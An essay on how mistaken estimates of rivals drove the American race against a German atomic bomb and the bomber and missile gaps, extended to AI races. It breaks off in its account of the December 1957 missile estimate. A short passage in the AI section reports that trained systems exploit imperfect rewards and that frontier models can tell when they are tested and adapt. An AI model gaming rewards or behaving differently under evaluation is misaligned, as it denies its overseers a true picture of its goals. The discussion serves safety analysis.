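# Overestimating a rival's progress: the German atomic bomb, the missile gap and races in AI

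## How a belief about a rival can start a race

In a technology race, two or more states or companies hurry to build the same thing because each fears what would follow if another had it first. That fear rests on a belief about the rival, and the belief can be wrong. Officials or scientists become convinced that a rival is close to a powerful weapon, so their government starts a crash programme, a project given exceptional money and priority so that it finishes far sooner than normal, and accepts dangers it would otherwise refuse. Better information later shows that the rival had a phantom programme, one that was small, abandoned or absent. During the Second World War, scientists in the United States raced against a German atomic bomb project that Germany had decided in 1942 not to pursue on any scale. Around 1960, American analysts feared a large Soviet force of intercontinental ballistic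 missiles (ICBMs, which can carry nuclear warheads between continents), but the Soviet Union had four.

Daniel Ellsberg compared these two cases in his 2017 memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*. He had worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield extended the comparison to artificial intelligence and warned that well-meaning experts might one day push for a race against an opponent who was not racing.

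Rivals can also be faster than expected. Belfield mentions an American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the first Soviet test came in 1949, four years after the American one. The problem is therefore inaccurate estimates, whether too high or too low.

### The three parts of an estimate

An intelligence estimate is a judgement about something the analyst cannot simply look up. The most formal American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgement of the US intelligence agencies, in which agencies may record dissent. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office for most of the 1950s and 1960s, illustrated the difficulty in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) with an officer's report on a reconnaissance flight. The officer first describes a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which the camera recorded.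 The officer then says it is almost certainly a military airfield, an inference from the parked aircraft and the look of the support area that Kent puts at about 90 per cent. Finally, the officer says that the other country could easily lengthen the runways and make the field a strategic base, and that sooner or later it probably will. The officer has almost no evidence about whether it will, and there may be none to find, because the other government may not have decided.

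Kent sorted statements by how well anyone could know them. Statements about a rival's strength can also be sorted by subject, into what the rival has now, what it could build, and what it has decided to build. The first two concern capability and the third concerns intention.

Estimates of what a rival has, what it can build and what it plans to build can go wrong in different ways. Suppose a country called Upland is watching a missile plant in a rival country, Lowland. Lowland actually has two finished missiles, could build twelve a year, and has ordered four a year.

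- Upland's analysts see twenty long crates beside the plant and report twenty missiles. Eighteen of the crates hold drainage pipe. The false alarm is that Lowland is already armed.
- Suppose they count correctly but measure the assembly hall, find room to finish ten missiles a month, and report a capacity of 120 a year. They do not know that every missile needs a guidance unit from a workshop that makes one a month. Now the false alarm is that Lowland could pull ahead within a year.
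- Suppose they get the stock and the capacity right and take for granted that Lowland will run the plant flat out. They forecast sixty new missiles in five years, where the actual order will produce twenty. This alarm is about a decision nobody in Lowland has taken.

Upland could correct its count of missiles by looking more closely at the crates, and its estimate of Lowland's capacity by consulting an engineer who knew about guidance units. To learn what Lowland has decided, Upland needs a source close to Lowland's cabinet, or it has to wait. Upland could also make each mistake in the other direction, by missing missiles in a tunnel, a second workshop or a secret order for more.

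Real intelligence agencies have mostly concentrated on what they had evidence for. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, reviewed Cold War practice for the agency. His *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* reports that virtually all collection and analysis went to Soviet capabilities, while judgements about intentions were more often assumptions. Even estimates of existing weapons could be wrong. A CIA memorandum of August 1950 credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs that it could use against the United States, but the Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons that year.

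The political scientist Yarhi-Milo describes a "capabilities thesis", which holds that a state should consider an adversary's military forces when assessing the adversary's intentions. The argument is reasonable, because building forces costs money and making statements doesn't, so forces are the better guide. But the inference is only as reliable as the count of those forces. If analysts overestimate the forces and then infer hostile plans from them, the plans seem to confirm the estimate even though they rest on the same error.

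### Mirror-imaging and the worst case

When analysts lack evidence about a rival's decisions, they often assume that it will do what their own side would do in its place. This is called mirror-imaging, and the CIA's *Revisiting Sherman Kent's Defense* describes it as expecting foreign leaders "to act like us". In the 1950s, American estimators feared a sizeable Soviet fleet of intercontinental bombers that never appeared. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), they presumed that the Soviet Union would follow the American lead and field one, though it had little experience of long-range bombardment.

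Mirror-imaging can lead analysts to underestimate a threat as well as exaggerate it. In 1976 Team B, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the NIEs on Soviet strategy. In its report, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), the panel charged that American analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans, wanting to move resources to civilian uses, planning only for defence, and running military programmes merely in response to American ones. Team B thought this made the estimates too mild. Whether or not the panel was right about the Soviet Union, a government that assumes its rival is like itself will expect the rival to be eager to build if it is eager itself, and cautious if it is cautious. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026) applies the concern to the United States and China, whose people differ in how they tend to perceive their surroundings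 and the other side's point of view.

The other substitute is the worst case. A worst-case estimate gives the most a rival could do, and its readers may take it for what the rival probably will do. Garthoff reports that American estimators mixed the two kinds of figure, and that nobody directly asked whether policy should answer the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. Leaning towards the most dangerous one seemed prudent, because an underestimate might end in defeat while an overestimate would bring only what Garthoff calls "over insurance". From 1946 to 1952 a series of estimates described Soviet capabilities for an attack on the West, usually at a date a year and a half to two years ahead, and that date moved later as time passed.

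This is reasonable as an argument about insurance, and a planner who must decide the size of an air defence force has good reason to ask for the upper figure. The argument fails if over-insurance does harm beyond the money spent, and whether it does depends largely on how the rival responds.

Readers can also misjudge the odds that an estimate is meant to convey. In March 1951 an NIE called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff had taken the phrase to mean considerably lower odds, and was jolted to hear Kent's figure. A more nervous reader would have overestimated the odds instead. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. He proposed fixed ranges ("probable"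 would mean 75 per cent, give or take 12 points) and a rule against putting an adjective in front of "possible". The scheme met with indifference and some laughter.

### The security dilemma

In the Upland example, Lowland's plans stay the same whatever Upland believes about them, but a real rival is also watching and may change its plans in response. John Herz, in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), described what happens when groups live side by side with no authority above them. Each fears attack and gathers power to be safe. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, in what Herz called a "vicious circle". Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the idea its standard form: many of the means by which a state tries to increase its own security decrease the security of others. Bars on a house's windows don't threaten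 the neighbours, but a navy strong enough to protect a country's shipping can also raid another country's coast.

Jervis starts with the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag, which each of them prefers to anything else. But a hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit does better to run first. In the equivalent case with two governments, each would most like neither to build a certain weapon. Its second choice is to build the weapon alone, its third is for both to build it, and its last is to hold back while the other builds.

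A government's choice then depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. As an illustration, suppose the four outcomes score 4, 3, 2 and 1, and *p* is the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so holding back is better only if *p* is above one half. If the worst outcome is instead a catastrophe scored at −5, holding back is worth 9*p* − 5, and it is better only if *p* is above seven eighths. With these scores, a government that sees more than a one-in-eight chance of a rival programme will start its own, even if it thinks a rival programme is unlikely and would prefer that nobody had one.

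Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited is the strongest force in the security dilemma. The American argument over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb was mainly about how much to fear a Soviet lead. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive one, while supporters thought it meant near-certain catastrophe. They could therefore have disagreed about the programme even if they had agreed on how much progress the Soviets had made.

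A false belief about a rival can become true if acting on it provokes the rival. Upland, convinced that Lowland is building at full speed, begins a crash programme. Lowland notices and raises its order from four missiles to twelve. Upland's analysts were wrong last year, but photographs now show the buildup they had reported. Garthoff found that Cold War estimators, with rare exceptions, missed this possibility altogether. They treated Soviet plans as fixed, although American programmes, which were based partly on their own estimates, could change those plans.

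The dilemma gets worse when governments don't understand it. A government that knows its own weapons are defensive may assume that its rival knows this too, so a rival that arms in response looks guilty. Jervis quotes US secretary of state Dean Acheson's response in 1949 to the idea that a country might feel threatened by the new NATO treaty: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Sometimes governments do not even consider restraint. A 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Persia before Russia did covered the cases in which Britain built, Russia built, or both built, but not the case in which neither did.

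The spiral describes states that would be content with what they have, so it does not fit one of the two historical cases, Germany under Hitler. Fear of Germany's ambitions was justified even where the estimate of its bomb project was wrong. Jervis also describes the opposite error. British leaders in the 1930s, anxious to avoid provoking a needless conflict, treated an aggressor as an insecure neighbour with limited grievances, and the policy "helped destroy Europe". Someone who has learned to question whether a rival's weapons programme really exists can make the same mistake.

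### Speed and safety in AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train them by adjusting a very large mathematical model to fit enormous quantities of data. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe at least a decade in which more data and computing power steadily improved performance. Many researchers expect this progress to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and perhaps soon afterwards to systems far beyond that. Some people also believe that the first country to build such systems could dominate the rest. Like the fear of a German monopoly on the bomb, that belief makes coming second seem catastrophic.

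A developer that hurries risks losing control of its own product. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and Rendall and colleagues explain why it is hard. Much training uses rewards that only approximate what the developer wants, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. It is also hard to tell from good behaviour in training why a system behaves well, since many different goals would produce the same behaviour there but lead to different behaviour later. Tests may not reveal which goal a system has learned, because frontier models can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the developer has to devise another test, look inside the model, or retrain it and start again, all of which takes time.

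How much of its lead a developer expects to lose by taking that time doesn't depend on its rivals, but whether it expects to stay ahead does. Suppose a proper round of testing and correction takes three months. A company that believes its nearest rival is a year behind can expect to do the work and keep a nine-month lead. If it believes the rival is one month behind, it expects the same work to leave it two months behind. The model and the danger are the same in both cases, and only the company's estimate differs. Rendall and colleagues argue that worries about a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible developers to cut corners in this way. They argue from incentives and don't show how often developers give in to them.

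People who favour racing accept much of the same reasoning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard because a comfortable lead would give it time to work on safety later. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use the time that way, or that China would stand by in the meantime. Even a willing developer can use a lead for safety only if it knows it has one, and a leader that wrongly believes its rival is close will be unwilling to delay even a month for safety work. The opposite error is also dangerous, because a careful developer that wrongly believes it is far ahead may still be testing when a careless one releases a less safe system.

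AI is also hard to estimate in all three respects. AI capabilities cannot be counted the way planes and missiles can. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who says that a country can fake an advance fairly easily and draw others into an expensive attempt to match it. As for intention, Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence, but that it may feel compelled to join one if the story of a race becomes widely accepted.

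## What the Allies believed about a German atomic bomb

The discovery behind the atomic bomb came from Germany. In December 1938 Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, in which a uranium atom can split in two when struck by a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus. Each split releases energy, and if it also releases neutrons that split further atoms, the splitting can continue as a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had patented the idea of an explosive chain reaction in 1934 without knowing which element would sustain one. By January 1939 physicists across the United States were discussing the German result. Robert Oppenheimer, later the scientific head of the American bomb project, drew a rough design for a bomb within a week of hearing about it.

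Szilard feared that German physicists were drawing the same conclusion. He wrote a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, warning that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, describes the signs of German interest that Szilard reported. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had taken over in Czechoslovakia, and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker was the son of a senior German diplomat. Both facts were consistent with a bomb project, but also with a government that only wanted to keep its options open.

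Roosevelt responded to the letter's warning by appointing an advisory committee, whose first grant was $6,000 for uranium oxide. The letter did not lead to a crash programme, and by November 1941 the government had spent only about $300,000 on fission research.

### The supposed German lead in 1942

By the summer of 1942 American scientists agreed that Germany was ahead. Their estimates of the lead ran from six months to two or even three years.

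The Allies had some reports from Europe. Travellers in 1939 described a large group in Berlin trying to separate the isotopes of uranium, forms of the element with slightly different masses. The rare light isotope, uranium-235, is the one that can fuel a bomb. Peter Debye, a Dutch physicist whom the Germans had forced out of his Berlin institute, reached the United States in January 1940. He said practically everyone in Germany who knew about atomic physics was going in and out of the building. The reports were right that Germany had a uranium project, but none gave its size.

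A more alarming report, that the Germans had a chain reaction going, was false. Szilard heard it in September 1941 from a colleague, who said the son of a German physicist had brought the news from Switzerland. In June 1942 Szilard passed it to Arthur Compton, who effectively led the American research. By mid-July Compton was citing "apparently reliable information", probably the same story, and guessing that the reaction had been running for two or three months. He then calculated how much radioactive material a German reactor could make, and warned that bombs filled with it might fall within months. Some scientists were so sure of a radioactive attack on Chicago at Christmas that they sent their families to the country.

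Most of the case for a German bomb, though, rested on Germany's resources. German scientists had won more Nobel Prizes than those of any other country, and many of the Americans had trained under them. Werner Heisenberg, the most admired of those who remained, had toured the United States in the summer of 1939 and turned down every offer of a post. Germany's conquests had given it uranium from Belgium, cyclotrons (machines that accelerate particles and can make traces of new elements) in Paris and Copenhagen, and Europe's only working heavy-water plant, at Rjukan in Norway. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons down, which makes a chain reaction easier to sustain. All this was fair evidence of what Germany could attempt, but the Americans assumed its decision to build a bomb and its progress towards one.

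In June 1942 Harold Urey, a chemist who worked on isotope separation, explicitly used the American schedule to estimate German progress. He thought it unsafe to assume that the Germans had been less efficient than the Americans. He reasoned that an American separation plant would take two years to build and that the Germans had a year's start, so they should have a plant running by the summer of 1943. The physicist Eugene Wigner made a similar timetable and expected the Germans to have enough material for at least one bomb by the same date. Compton told Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready.

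American progress made the fear worse. In the first half of 1942 American scientists found that a bomb would need less uranium than they had thought and would be at least three times as powerful. They reasoned that if they could build one, the Germans could too. This was sound as physics, but it did not show that anyone in Berlin had ordered a bomb. On 17 June Roosevelt approved the move from experiments to full-scale production.

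Bush tried to find the German plants by looking for unusual demand for electricity. By September he had given up, because Germany had enough spare power to run such a plant from the ordinary grid. In December he told the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff that "almost no real information is available". In the same report he wrote that Germany might be six months or a year ahead, much the same guess as in June.

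Half a year of fruitless searching might have lowered the estimate a little, but the Americans knew a good deal about German rockets, so they took the silence about uranium as a sign of exceptional secrecy. German journals kept printing papers on subjects that American censors had closed, and the Americans took those papers for a trick. If both silence and publication counted as signs of a hidden project, hardly any report from Germany could have reassured them.

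### What Germany was doing

The German project was small and largely academic. Its members called it the Uranium Club. The Army Ordnance Office, which developed the army's weapons, took charge of it when war began in September 1939. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) gives the project's wartime budget as about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket.

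Most of the German project's work was on reactors, which release energy slowly from a controlled chain reaction. Germany was roughly level with the United States in this work until the middle of 1942, when experimental reactors in Leipzig and Chicago both began to multiply neutrons. Neither reactor could sustain a chain reaction, so the story that had reached Szilard the previous September was wrong. After that the United States moved ahead quickly. The Leipzig reactor held 570 kg of uranium. By December Enrico Fermi in Chicago had more than 40 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide, and a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

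Germany turned away from a bomb in stages. In December 1941, with the invasion of Russia going badly, the government ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The Army Ordnance Office, under General Emil Leeb, therefore decided to return the uranium project to the civilian Reich Research Council. In a review of February 1942, the Office's staff praised the prospect of an explosive made from "element 94", now called plutonium, but the 140 research reports they summarised contained no work on producing it. In June Albert Speer, the minister of armaments, concluded that a bomb was out of reach and started the V-2 programme instead. Roosevelt approved full-scale production of an American bomb the same month. Houghton says that Hitler, not Speer, chose the rockets. In both accounts, Germany gave up on a bomb because it wanted weapons for the war it was fighting,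 and separating uranium isotopes looked too hard to finish before the war ended.

Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, rejects two versions of events common in popular accounts, one in which the Allies narrowly won a close race and another in which Heisenberg secretly sabotaged the German bomb. Hardly any historian accepts the sabotage story, which German scientists seem to have first offered after Hiroshima. The story gained support when the journalist Robert Jungk printed part of a letter Heisenberg had written him about resistance under a dictatorship, but left out the sentences in which Heisenberg denied having resisted Hitler.

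Belfield's version, in which scientists urged a race against an opponent who was not racing, is better supported, because historians agree that Germany made no industrial effort to build a bomb. They disagree about whether its scientists were trying to build one. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, says the answer depends on what "trying" means, since the scientists did as much as their resources allowed but the state did not try. Popp and colleagues think the scientists did not try either. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, took only a few days to work out how a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 would function. Nobody in Germany produced an equivalent analysis, so officials there never had a basis for deciding to build a bomb.

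Wellerstein rates German knowledge higher, because Army Ordnance estimated in 1942 that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kg of uranium-235, which was about right. Such an accurate estimate suggests that the Germans were not completely ignorant, though it doesn't show that anyone had worked out a design. On either view, Germany had a real programme, but Allied scientists imagined it to be many times larger than it was.

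### Could Germany have built a bomb?

The Allies' fear would look foolish if Germany could never have built a bomb. Popp and colleagues tested this with figures from two completed projects. They used the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, to show what a bomb required, and the V-2 rocket to show the most that Germany could spare. The V-2 took 2 billion marks and the labour of some 60,000 prisoners and forced workers, a third of whom died. The Manhattan Project cost 2 billion dollars. A mark was worth only 40 cents, but the German economy was less than half the size of the American one, so the two projects cost about the same share of each country's economy.

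A uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is little more than 1 per cent lighter than the common form, so a plant has to repeat the separation many times. The American separation plants at Oak Ridge cost about $1.2 billion, or 3 billion marks at the 1940 exchange rate, which was one and a half times the cost of the V-2. By the end of the war Oak Ridge was using almost 1 per cent of American electricity, and the same amount would have been about 3 per cent of Germany's. Even so, by August 1945 it had made only enough uranium for one bomb. German plants on this scale would also have been easy targets for Allied bombers.

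Plutonium offered a cheaper route to a bomb than separating uranium isotopes. It forms inside a reactor that runs on ordinary uranium, and chemists can extract it because it is a different element. The American plutonium works at Hanford cost $390 million, about half as much as the V-2 program. A reactor makes roughly three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, so a 100-megawatt reactor would need 80 days to make the 6 kg for a bomb. Germany never came near building a reactor of that size. Heisenberg's last experiment, in 1945, had 1,400 kg of heavy water. The first American heavy-water reactor held 6,300 kg and ran at 0.3 megawatts, at which it would take about seventy years to make enough plutonium for a bomb.

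A German programme would then have had to extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel, probably in caverns that bombs could not reach. Its designers would also have needed to fire a set of explosive charges within about a millionth of a second of one another. German engineers' experience with shaped explosives might have helped.

Time was the tightest limit on a German bomb. To change the course of the war, the bombs had to be ready by the Normandy landings of June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest. Physicists on both sides got the clue to the plutonium route only in June 1940, from an American article on the new elements. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany might have been able to build a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a coordinated, aggressive project by about mid-1940, but that even then success was very unlikely. At that time Germany had just defeated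 France and saw no need for such a weapon.

These findings support the fear of 1939 and 1940 better than the forecasts of 1942. At the start of the war a German bomb was possible, no American could rule out that work had begun, and a Nazi monopoly would have been terrible enough to justify acting even if it was unlikely. But Compton, Urey and Wigner expected German bombs or bomb material in 1943, which is earlier than Popp and colleagues allow even in their most favourable case. The three scientists could not have known this, since nobody had yet built the plants. Compton also expected American bombs in 1944, a year too soon, so the error about Germany came partly from underestimating how hard it was to build a bomb.

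The captured assets also helped Germany less than the Americans supposed. Heisenberg blocked a plan to bring the Copenhagen cyclotron to Germany, with help from Weizsäcker, whose family connection had been one of the worries in the letter to Roosevelt. Another German physicist, Wolfgang Gentner, kept the Uranium Club from using the cyclotron in Paris.

### Correcting the estimate

The American intelligence services had no spies who could recognise a bomb project, and the scientists who knew what to look for had no experience of spying. In September 1943 General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, asked Leslie Groves to take over all foreign atomic intelligence. Groves, an army engineer, had run the Manhattan Project for a year and had staff who understood both atomic research and intelligence work.

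Houghton describes how Groves's officers, Robert Furman in Washington and Horace Calvert in London, began to look for particular people and places. They traced the addresses of German physicists and compared aerial photographs of the uranium mines, measuring the heaps of ore to estimate output. They also listed refineries, laboratories and power plants, and crossed each one off only after showing that it was doing other work.

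Groves understood that the Germans might not proceed as the Americans had, but this made him more anxious. He worried that they might have found a much simpler method, or might make plutonium quickly by exposing prisoners to radiation. The fear about prisoners was plausible, since Popp and colleagues also assume that a German programme would have used forced labour.

Meanwhile, the Allies attacked the heavy-water plant in Norway. Norwegian commandos wrecked its equipment in February 1943. British intelligence first estimated that the plant would be out of action for at least two years, then reduced this to twelve months, but the Germans had repaired it by April. The Allies underestimated how fast Germany could repair the plant even while they exaggerated the German programme as a whole. In November, 140 American bombers struck the site, and the Germans decided to move production to Germany.

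In March 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Furman about a newly published German paper on uranium. Taken at face value, the paper implied that the Germans were far behind, but Oppenheimer warned that they might be feigning ignorance. To resolve that doubt, the Allies had to see work that the Germans had not chosen to publish.

This was the purpose of Alsos, a mission of scientists and soldiers that followed the Allied armies. It arrived in Italy in December 1943 and found little there. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg and rounded up several German physicists who were posing as medics, but they gave nothing away under questioning. According to Big Think, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, read their papers and found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The magazine's explanation, that the Germans did not realise how to refine uranium-235, is too simple. According to Popp and colleagues,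 German scientists had seen the promise of centrifuges for this purpose but never got beyond experiments.

The captured papers were much harder to dismiss as a trick than journal articles. By the end of that month, Goudsmit had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Final confirmation came when Alsos captured the remaining sites and scientists at the end of the war, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. Preston (2017) writes that the Allies did not know there was no threat until shortly before Germany's surrender, but Goudsmit had reached that conclusion about six months earlier.

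### Did Britain already know?

Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, argues that British intelligence knew in mid-1942 that there would be no German bomb, and left the Americans unaware of this until the end of 1943. Watson's main evidence comes from Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian scientist who spied for Britain. Rosbaud heard of the German decision not to build a bomb at a gathering of physicists in Berlin in early June 1942, and sent the news through Norway. In London, R. V. Jones, who studied enemy science, noticed that German journals were suddenly printing fission research from 1940 and 1941, and inferred that the authorities had first kept it secret and then lost interest. Three German physicists who visited the heavy-water plant told the Norwegian resistance that Germany was not working on a bomb. An informant at the plant added that its heavy water was going to two addresses,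 at least one of them purely academic, rather than to a central facility. Watson takes this as confirmation that the German work was still experimental.

Other records support part of this. Peierls surveyed German publications from the first years of the war and found no sign of a project that occupied many scientists. He and the physicist Klaus Fuchs were similarly calm in a report they wrote in August 1942. British experts had good reason to doubt that Germany had a crash programme, based partly on the kind of open publication that the Americans regarded as deception.

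The evidence doesn't show that Britain knew there was no German bomb. Fuchs had warned that one of the German papers might be meant to mislead, and Popp and colleagues think no prudent intelligence officer would have taken such signs as proof. Houghton writes that the British spent the rest of the war looking for a link between Germany's scientists, its materials and its industry. Britain also sent commandos to Norway twice after Rosbaud's report. In the first attempt, in November 1942, the gliders crashed, killing most of the men, and the Germans executed the survivors. A government sure that there was no German bomb would have had little reason to take that risk, though Britain may have acted as a precaution or to satisfy Groves, who had pressed for the attack.

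The idea that London deliberately withheld information is harder to test. Watson suggests several motives, such as protecting sources, a quarrel over nuclear cooperation, and a fear that good news would weaken the Allied effort, but quotes no order to withhold anything. Poor sharing is plausible even without a deliberate decision, since Groves's officers made contact with their British counterparts only in January 1944. In December 1941, however, Urey had brought home a British report that Germany was using Norwegian heavy hydrogen to make a material suited to reactors, which added to the alarm.

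Watson also suggests that the news could have spared the United States the race. This seems unlikely, because Roosevelt approved full-scale production within two weeks of Rosbaud's gathering, and officials who suspected tricks in German journals would probably have wanted confirmation of a single spy's report.

### What Germany believed about the Allies

German scientists made the opposite mistake, because they thought they led the world and did not check. After Germany's defeat, the British held ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones, and recorded their reaction to the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg first suggested that some American "dilettante" had bluffed the authorities. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, treats the transcripts with caution because only an English translation survives and the scientists may have suspected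 the microphones. Kurt Diebner, who had run a separate research group, barely spoke.

A German message from early 1945 supports the same conclusion. German intelligence asked an agent in the United States, whom the FBI secretly controlled, where the Americans were making heavy water and how their laboratories protected people from radiation. Someone trying to build a reactor would ask these questions. The Americans already had enormous reactors at Hanford, which used graphite instead of heavy water. The Germans did not ask about uranium separation at all.

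In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, and deduced that they had a secret project. The Germans could have noticed this too. Hahn mentioned the lack of publications at Farm Hall, but nobody in Germany seems to have drawn Flerov's conclusion in time.

Wellerstein counts this lack of fear among the reasons Germany never pushed for a bomb. The Americans imagined a German bomb because German physics had such a high reputation, and the Germans dismissed the idea of an American one for the same reason. After the war, the Americans again misjudged a rival by its scientific reputation. Houghton shows that their low opinion of Soviet science helped persuade them that the first Soviet bomb was still years away.

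## How the bomber and missile gaps were calculated and corrected

By the mid-1950s American officials no longer doubted that the Soviet Union could build advanced weapons, but they had few ways to find out how many it was building. The Soviet authorities closed most of the country to foreigners and punished citizens who talked to them. For most of the decade no Western intelligence agency had a spy with access to the missile programme.

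Analysts could not count Soviet bombers and missiles directly, so they estimated the numbers. They started from something they had seen, such as aircraft at a parade or a missile test, and worked out how many aircraft or missiles a factory of a given size could build. They then assumed that Soviet leaders had decided to use that capacity, and projected the result several years ahead. This method led to two false alarms in quick succession, the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap", which were supposed Soviet leads in long-range bombers and ICBMs.

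### How 28 aircraft became 500

On 13 July 1955, Soviet Aviation Day, American air attachés in Moscow watched 28 new long-range bombers, which the Americans called Bisons, fly past in groups of ten, nine and nine. In a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the missile gap, the journalist Fred Kaplan explains that Air Force intelligence assumed the Soviet Union had built about twice as many Bisons as it flew. The year before, the attachés had seen between 12 and 20 at a rehearsal, and analysts had used the same reasoning to infer that 25 to 40 existed.

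The analysts then turned to the factory in Moscow. Americans could not go in, but they could watch the runway. New aircraft flew to a nearby air base and never came back, so every take-off meant another finished bomber. German reconnaissance photographs from the war showed how much floor space the plant had. American aircraft companies supplied a "learning curve", a formula for how output rises as a factory gains experience. The analysts also assumed that the plant worked two shifts, and that the Soviet Union would open a second plant once the first reached its peak. On this basis the 1956 NIE predicted that in four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. At one point the Air Force expected 600 to 800 Bisons.

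Suppose a factory makes 4 bombers a month for five years, or 240 in total. An analyst who thinks it makes 5 a month will overestimate the total by 12 after one year and by 60 after five. If the analyst also assumes a learning curve that raises monthly output by one aircraft each year, the five-year forecast rises to 420. If the analyst then expects a second factory to make 5 a month in the last two years, the forecast reaches 540, more than twice the true figure. Of the 300 extra bombers, only 60 come from the misjudged monthly rate. The other 240 come from assumptions about future growth, which nobody could check by observing aircraft on the runway.

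The forecast of 500 bombers also seemed to have independent support, but that support depended on an assumption about Soviet intentions. American studies of possible targets had found that the Soviet Union would need about 500 intercontinental bombers to attack everything analysts supposed it wanted to attack. The analysts had no Soviet source for this supposed war plan. Kaplan writes that they accepted whatever evidence fitted the assumption and discounted the rest.

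### The missing tail numbers

A CIA division that studied the Soviet economy made the correction. Its head, Edward Proctor, had access to the bomber data because his staff were trying to calculate Soviet military spending. They knew from other industries that they could use serial numbers to work out when a factory had made something and how many it had made. They applied this method to the numbers on the Bisons' tails, which were legible in some of the attachés' photographs.

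The Air Force assumed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. Proctor's staff found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This suggested that the factory built them in batches of five, and so was producing about half as many as the NIE estimated.

Air Force analysts replied that the sample was too small and that the missing aircraft might not have been photographed. That objection would have been fair if the gaps were the only evidence, but other markings showed when the factory had made each aircraft. About as much time had passed between numbers 22 and 24 as between 24 and 31. Either the factory had built seven aircraft in the time it had just taken to build two, or it had skipped numbers 25 to 29 and built two aircraft in both periods.

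Because the Bisons were built in batches of five, the factory was also not working two shifts at full capacity, and the 28 bombers at the air show may have been the only ones in existence. Some analysts later suggested that the same aircraft had flown past twice, but nobody has confirmed this.

American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, and the expected bomber fleet still did not appear. Howard Stoertz, who joined the CIA's estimates staff that year, told WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that between 1956 and 1958 analysts noticed that the bombers were not reaching Soviet air force units and apparently were not leaving the factories. By February 1960 the intelligence agencies estimated, in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, that the Soviet Union would have 135 heavy bombers in the middle of that year. Even the U.S. Air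 Force expected no more than 200 by 1964. The figure of 135 was also an estimate, but by then the agencies had good information on bomber production and bomber units.

The dispute was still unsettled when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Kaplan argues that analysts could then keep predicting the large Soviet striking force they had always expected, by saying that the Soviet Union had chosen to build it out of missiles instead of bombers. In his account, Air Force intelligence essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

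### The missile estimate of December 1957

In March 1957 the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* described positive intelligence on the subject as minimal. The Soviet Union announced in August that it had tested an ICBM, and it launched satellites in October and November. On 10 December the agencies approved the conclusions of a special estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), which forecast that the Soviet Union would have up to 10 prototype ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

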